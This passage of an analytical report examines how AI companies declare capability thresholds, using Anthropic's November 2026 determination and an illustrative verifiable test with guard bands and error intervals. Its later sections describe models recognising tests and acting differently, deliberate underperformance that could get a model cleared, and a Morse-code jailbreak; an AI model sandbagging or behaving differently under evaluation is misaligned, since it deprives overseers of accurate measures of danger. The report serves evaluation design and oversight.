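| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to identify one in time, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the judgment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

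"May imminently meet" is a very weak forecast. It would have looked prescient if Anthropic had met the threshold within days, but because it says only "may", it would not have been wrong even if Anthropic had taken years.

The last two rows are one day apart but do not contradict each other, because the first is about a particular model and the second is about the company's pace. In the system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff. In the prospectus, it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

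Anthropic added that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. Anthropic first declared this threshold met in its share offering, so people who followed only its safety pages could have missed it.

The difference between a model and a company also affects Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement does not apply yet. The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold, including logging all critical AI development and publishing risk reports "subject to external review." But a footnote describes the list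 as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not as additional plans. It is therefore unclear from the text whether the November determination obliges Anthropic to get an outside review.

### Marking the determination

Anthropic's determination does well on one of the six parts and poorly on most of the others:

| Part | What Anthropic supplied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event or quantity | A doubled pace of progress, two comparisons and a plausible link to automation | The index, the baseline figures and the models it has in mind |
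| Named source and judge | Anthropic judges itself, using internal data | A public source and an independent judge |
| Issue date on record | 10 November 2026, in a public filing with earlier versions to compare | Nothing important |
| Window | None | A date by which the doubling should be visible |
| Probability or error bounds | None | How likely Anthropic thinks the doubling is, and how large |
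| Rule for unclear cases | None | What happens if indexes disagree, or if the cause is unclear |

The statement in the prospectus is more reliably dated than almost any other statement about a safety threshold, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission keeps each version of the document and Anthropic can't quietly change the text afterward. Anthropic also has reason to word it carefully, because companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus.

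The lack of a time window is the biggest obstacle to checking the forecast. Suppose Anthropic's models improve in 2027 at only 1.5 times the old pace. The company could say that it was mistaken, that it had meant models due in 2028, or that a different index shows a doubling. The November filing would not be enough to decide between these answers.

Even with a deadline, the expectation could turn out wrong in more than one way. The pace might not double. It might double mainly because Anthropic hired more people or bought more chips. Or AI might double the pace once and then bring no further acceleration, which would not meet the condition that Anthropic tightened in July. A later reviewer would want to report on each separately, because if the pace doubled mainly through hiring or more chips, Anthropic would have forecast the pace correctly but the danger incorrectly.

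The forecast could also affect its own outcome, as the Ebola projections of 2014 may have done. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. If they did, perhaps partly because of announcements like this one, the doubling might never appear in the data, but that would not show that Anthropic had been wrong to expect it. Anthropic could have allowed for this by making its forecast conditional on the industry continuing to invest and train models at roughly the planned rate.

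Anthropic seems to have more precise forecasts. METR lists forecasts of metrics for future models among the material it saw but could not describe. METR's staff may therefore be able to judge later how accurate those forecasts were, but the public can't.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions probably justifies withholding some details, such as which training methods it expects to work, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a single probability and a date. A rival who learned that Anthropic gave a 70% chance of a doubled pace by the end of 2027 would learn very little about how to achieve that pace. Anthropic could also have published a cryptographic hash of the full forecasts on 10 November and promised to reveal them in two years.

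### Acting before the evidence is complete

The best argument for counting expectations is that the evidence arrives late. An improvement shows up in a benchmark only after researchers have done the work, trained a model and tested it, and one good model doesn't establish a trend. METR had about a year of data on the faster period, including scores from unreleased models, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited until it could confidently observe a doubling might wait through several more generations of models.

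On 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Almost four months passed between 15 July and the publication of METR's finding that the company might have crossed the threshold by that date. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as in nearly eight months at the old pace.

Acting early also risks less than acting late, at least for the measures Anthropic has planned. If Anthropic starts keeping fuller logs of its AI development and the acceleration never comes, it will have wasted some money and staff time, but if the acceleration is real and it starts a year late, it may have lost track of how its own models were made. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that it could "lose visibility" into some of its processes as AI takes over more of the work.

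The main argument against relying on expectations is that they give the company too much freedom. "Observe or expect" has been in the policy since April, so Anthropic could have made the same determination in August, when its private estimate was already just below two. It may have learned something decisive between August and November, such as the results of a new internal model, or may have decided that METR's review had made the old answer hard to defend, since it published the new one five days after the review, or both. Without the forecasts, outsiders cannot tell why the answer changed, and a company relying on unpublished expectations could just as easily decline to declare a threshold met.

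A company selling shares may be glad to tell investors that its technology is improving at twice the usual rate. It also wants to disclose every serious risk before the sale, in case something goes wrong and shareholders sue. Neither motive would make Anthropic's determination false, but both are reasons to want evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

Anthropic's determination has some value even though nobody can check it. Admitting to having met a threshold brings a company scrutiny and extra work, so the admission is stronger evidence than a denial would be, and METR's independent figure of about two makes it believable. Anthropic was probably right to let expectations count, but it was a mistake to publish the conclusion without the forecast behind it. Including a date, a probability and a named index would have taken little effort.

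Anthropic will have another chance to supply them in its next risk report, which is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. The policy requires the report to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds.

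## How to write a capability threshold that can be judged

A company can write a threshold with all six parts in less than a page. The example below covers a harmless ability, completing software tasks. The company is imaginary, and its models are well behind the best, so tasks that take a few hours are still hard for them.

> A model reaches the threshold if it can pass at least 50% of software tasks that take a skilled programmer four to eight hours. The judge, a named testing organization with no stake in the company, tests the company's most capable model, released or not, between 1 and 30 June 2027. For each test, the judge commissions 400 new tasks that fit a public description and keeps them secret. At least two programmers with about five years' experience must have finished each task, in four to eight hours on average, and a program must be able to check the result. Three of the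 judge's engineers, with help from the company, first spend ten working days getting the best results they can from the model on 40 practice tasks, using any tools, instructions and settings. They then freeze the setup, and the model gets one attempt at each test task, with up to $200 of computing per task. Two reviewers read every pass that looks like cheating and count it as a failure if they agree that it is. The judge publishes the number of passes by 15 July. If the model passes 180 tasks or fewer, the judge rules that it is below the threshold. If it passes more than 180, or the judge can't finish the test, the company must apply its stronger safeguards from 1 August. On 4 January 2027, the company forecasts a 35% chance that the model will pass more than 180 tasks and a 15% chance that it will pass at least 220.

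Much of this test follows METR's procedure for measuring time horizons. METR also adjusts its setup on a small practice set before running a separate test set, and has people review suspected cheating. But METR gives a model six attempts at each task, while this test gives one attempt at each of more tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed about a third, so a second attempt at the same task often adds nothing. If the model passes the remaining third half the time, four attempts at each of 25 tasks give only as much information as single attempts at about 33 tasks.

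The company forecasts the number of passes because everyone can see it. The model's true pass rate is the share it would pass of all the tasks that fit the description, and nobody can observe that share.

If two people each spend about six hours on every task, 400 tasks take about 4,800 hours and cost about $480,000 at $100 an hour.

### Results close to the limit

The pass mark of 180 is set 20 below half of 400 to allow for luck in the choice of tasks.

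Suppose the company had saved money by using only 100 tasks, and its model had passed 42 of them. A good way to put an error range on a pass rate is the Wilson interval, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends over the usual textbook formula. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

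where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Result | Pass rate | 95% interval | Shown to be below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of 100 | 42% | 33 to 52% | No |
| 168 of 400 | 42% | 37 to 47% | Yes |

The pass rate is the same in both rows, but only the larger test shows that the model is below the limit.

The textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give nearly the same intervals here, but it fails badly when the pass rate is near 0 or 100%. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a small test, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model could never pass one. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11%. The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

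### Guard bands

Factories make the same kind of decision about parts that measure close to a limit. Under the simplest rule in JCGM 106, the international guide to these decisions (JCGM, 2012), an inspector accepts any part that measures within the limit. If a part measures almost exactly at the limit, the inspector has up to a 50% chance of being wrong.

A guard band is a gap between the true limit and the measured value at which the decision changes. It makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, so it should reduce whichever kind does more harm. In JCGM's speed limit example, the mistake to avoid is a wrong ticket. The limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should write tickets only from about 107 km/h.

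A manufacturer that wants to avoid shipping bad parts puts the guard band on the other side. In another of the guide's examples, a machine makes electrical resistors, and 10 in every 100 are outside the specification. The supplier accepts only those that measure at least slightly inside the limits. It ships 84 of the 100, and only about one of those is bad, but 7 of the 16 it rejects are good.

An AI company that wrongly declares a model below a dangerous threshold exposes other people to the danger, while a false alarm mostly wastes the company's own money and time. The guard band should therefore be below the limit, as in the imaginary company's threshold. That guard band is 20 tasks wide, or 5 percentage points, which is twice the standard uncertainty of a 400-task test near 50%. According to JCGM, an international standard for manufactured parts also uses twice the standard uncertainty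 by default. With 100 tasks, the guard band has to be 10 points wide, and the judge can clear a model only if it passes 40 or fewer.

A result of 42 out of 100 doesn't show whether the model is above or below the limit. The company then has to apply its safeguards by default, under the rule that a company should act when it can't rule out a danger. The same applies to 181 to 219 passes out of 400. At 220 or more, the test shows that the model is above the limit, which is why the company also forecasts that number.

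This default produces false alarms:

| True pass rate | Chance of safeguards, 100 tasks | Chance of safeguards, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 38% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 42% | 62% | 10% |
| 45% | 82% | 48% |
| 50% | 97% | 97% |

In every row except the last, an alarm would be false. A model with a true rate of 42% sets off a false alarm 62% of the time with 100 tasks, but 10% of the time with 400. If the true rate is exactly 50%, either test wrongly clears the model about 3% of the time.

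If a company's models keep improving, a false alarm mainly means that it adopts safeguards early. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, and that a model's odds of passing a task double at the same rate. A model would then go from 40% to 50% in about two months, and from 45% to 50% in about one. With the smaller test, the company would therefore adopt safeguards about a month earlier than with the larger one. Whether avoiding that extra month justifies adding 300 tasks depends on the safeguards.

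The company must also agree in advance to run the test only once per model. If it could run a fresh test whenever it disliked the result, a model at exactly 50% would have about a 23% chance of being cleared at least once in ten tries. Even adding 300 tasks to an inconclusive 100-task test raises the risk of wrongly clearing such a model from 3% to about 5%, because it gives the company a second chance.

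Companies may prefer to put the guard band above the limit, so that they have to act only once a test clearly shows the ability. Anthropic's promise to delay development only on "clear evidence" about its competitors works like the speeding rule. That rule is meant to avoid the injustice of punishing an innocent driver, but a company that adds safeguards a month early suffers no injustice.

### Weak elicitation

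The interval accounts only for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts. The result also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models on 161 general tasks with different reasoning budgets, which limit how much a model can think before it acts. The pass rates count only tasks that the model passed on all three attempts:

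| Model | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 34.2% | 55.9% |

A judge applying a 50% limit would have cleared Gemini at the low or medium budget but not at the high one. The difference of almost 24 points is about three times the margin of error due to the number of tasks. GPT-5.4's results hardly changed across budgets, so no standard correction would work for every model.

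*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that tests with a fixed computing budget can increasingly understate what the best models can do, and recommends reporting results at a range of budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't say how the ability was elicited is only a claim about one test setup.

The imaginary threshold fixes the staff, time and budget, so the result is repeatable but may not be the best the model can do. The judge could measure the shortfall by giving a second team three times as long on some of the tasks. If that team raises the pass rate by 4 percentage points, the judge should lower the pass mark by 16 tasks, from 180 to 164. The model that passed 168 tasks, with a 95% interval ending at 47%, would then no longer be cleared.

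For a dangerous ability, the testing budget should match what an attacker could spend. Stelling and colleagues include this among their criteria for safety frameworks, and gave half marks to one company that listed methods such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) but never showed that these matched what attackers might do. Even extensive testing can miss a harmful ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability.

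### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results either way. It might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. In hazardous episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when it showed suspicion and 39% of the time when it didn't. This doesn't prove the suspicion made it safer, because more obviously dangerous situations could both look like tests and make the model careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where it should refuse, but then decided the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

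Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed how strongly a model believed it was being tested. In some, the model's behavior changed, but the amount and direction varied between models. Another study found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models had small effects at most. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to whether a model recognizes a test, because the model may recognize it without writing about it.

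Most of this evidence is about whether models behave safely, while a capability test measures what they can do. A model would have to fail tasks on purpose to distort the result, but occasional deliberate failures would be enough. If a model with a true pass rate of 50% deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could pass, its measured rate would drop to 45%, and its chance of being cleared on 400 tasks would rise from 3% to 52%.

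*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests narrowing any safety claim when a model is known to behave differently in tests. The judge in the illustration could rule only that the model "passed 168 tasks under these conditions." The judge could also disguise some tasks as ordinary work and compare the pass rates. If the model does much better on the disguised tasks, the company should have to apply its safeguards regardless of how many tasks the model passed in total.

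### Tasks that stand in for something else

A company would test a model on software exercises because doing well on them might go with a worrying ability, such as automating AI research, but this connection can be weak.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

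Programming tests may also exaggerate how fast models improve in general. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. So abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

These results suggest that a software test overstates how useful a model would be in a real job, but they don't show that tests of dangerous abilities also overstate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. One reason is that these tests usually assess one tool at a time, while an attacker could combine several.

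A wider error range on the pass rate can't fix this, because the error is in the assumption about what the pass rate represents. The company should state that assumption as a separate forecast, such as a 70% chance that any model able to automate an entry-level programmer's job would pass at least half of the tasks. People could check that forecast once such models exist.

### Training to the test

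A company that knows exactly what the test is can train a model for it. At a capability threshold, the company benefits from a low score, although people usually worry about companies raising their scores. The company could train the model to fail or refuse tasks that look like the test while leaving the ability intact for customers who phrase their requests differently.

Sealed tests make this harder. In the illustration, the company sees the description and the practice tasks but not the 400 test tasks, and the judge uses each set only once. The judge can also run the model on similar public tasks. If it passes 60% of those and 42% of the sealed ones, someone should find out why. The company may have trained on the public tasks, or the sealed tasks may be harder than described.

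Outsiders can't check the quality of tasks they haven't seen, and a set with many broken tasks would make any model look weak. In 2025, Painter called for much more peer review of dangerous-capability tests, including review of whether a company had made its tests hard enough to find a model's limit or had only explored what it could do. For software tasks, the judge can publish the whole set after the test, along with the model's attempts. A hash published beforehand would prove that the tasks hadn't changed.

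### Dangerous details

A biology test can't be published afterward, because a good set of tasks might help someone make a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that better methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may also be too sensitive to share.

A company can safely publish most of what makes a threshold verifiable, including the number of tasks, the experts' background, the time and money spent on elicitation, the pass mark, the judge's name and the result. Only the tasks and methods need to stay secret. A second group of cleared experts could check that the tasks fit the public description.

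The judge also needs the right to tell readers when information has been withheld. Before studying Anthropic's pace of research, METR agreed that the company could remove confidential information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. Readers could then tell which conclusions they had to take on trust, though they still couldn't check them.

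Good judges are also scarce. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that it lacks the capacity to cover every notable model. A company that names an outside judge should therefore book the test in advance. Anterola and colleagues want companies to share a measurement procedure, which would also save judges from learning a new one for every company.

### Tests that age

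A test that challenges today's models may be easy for next year's. The imaginary company can use tasks of four to eight hours only because its models are behind the frontier. For a company at the frontier, the tasks might have to be ten times as long, and timing two people on each of 400 tasks would cost nearly $5 million.

Changing a test's tasks also changes what the test measures. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new set measured something slightly different, but considered the change worthwhile. A company that can replace its test at any time could do so just before a model fails it.

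The company could reduce this risk by promising to review the test every January, give 60 days' notice of any change, and run the old and new sets on the same models. If several models near the limit pass 50% of the old tasks but only 44% of the new ones, the limit on the new set should start at about 44%, unless the company openly decides to change how much ability it will accept. Any forecast registered under the old test should still be judged by it.

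At some point, no affordable set of tasks will be hard enough. Painter suggests that companies may then need other triggers, such as incident reports or measures of how people use the models. These can also have definitions, dates and judges, but an incident report comes only after something has gone wrong.

### Comparison with a published rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) offers a broader way to judge what companies write. It has seven criteria with 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion a mark from A to F, through a survey, a panel of experts or an audit. By its own account, it contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade may not know what to write instead. The imaginary threshold supplies one, and the two overlap only partly:

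| Part | Nearest item in the rubric | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event or quantity | Clarity; pass/fail criteria for tests | 50% of tasks that fit a public description |
| Named source and judge | Audits by third parties | A named testing organization |
| Issue date on record | None | 4 January 2027 |
| Window | None | June 2027, with the result by 15 July |
| Probability or error bounds | Safety margins | A guard band of 20 tasks; forecasts of 35% and 15% |
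| Rule for unclear cases | None | Safeguards apply |

The rubric's test of comprehensiveness is whether third parties could carry out the framework independently from the description alone, and it is useful for any threshold. Before adopting a threshold, a company could give the text to two outside teams and ask each to test the same older model. If the teams disagree about whether the model meets the threshold, the company can find the ambiguous words before any decision depends on them.

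The rubric also covers points the illustration leaves out, including whether the safeguards would work, whether the company has the staff to apply them, and whether employees have a reason to comply. The credibility criterion is a clear and well-supported explanation of how the framework would keep risks acceptable. The imaginary threshold would fail that criterion because nothing in it connects a 50% pass rate with any harm.
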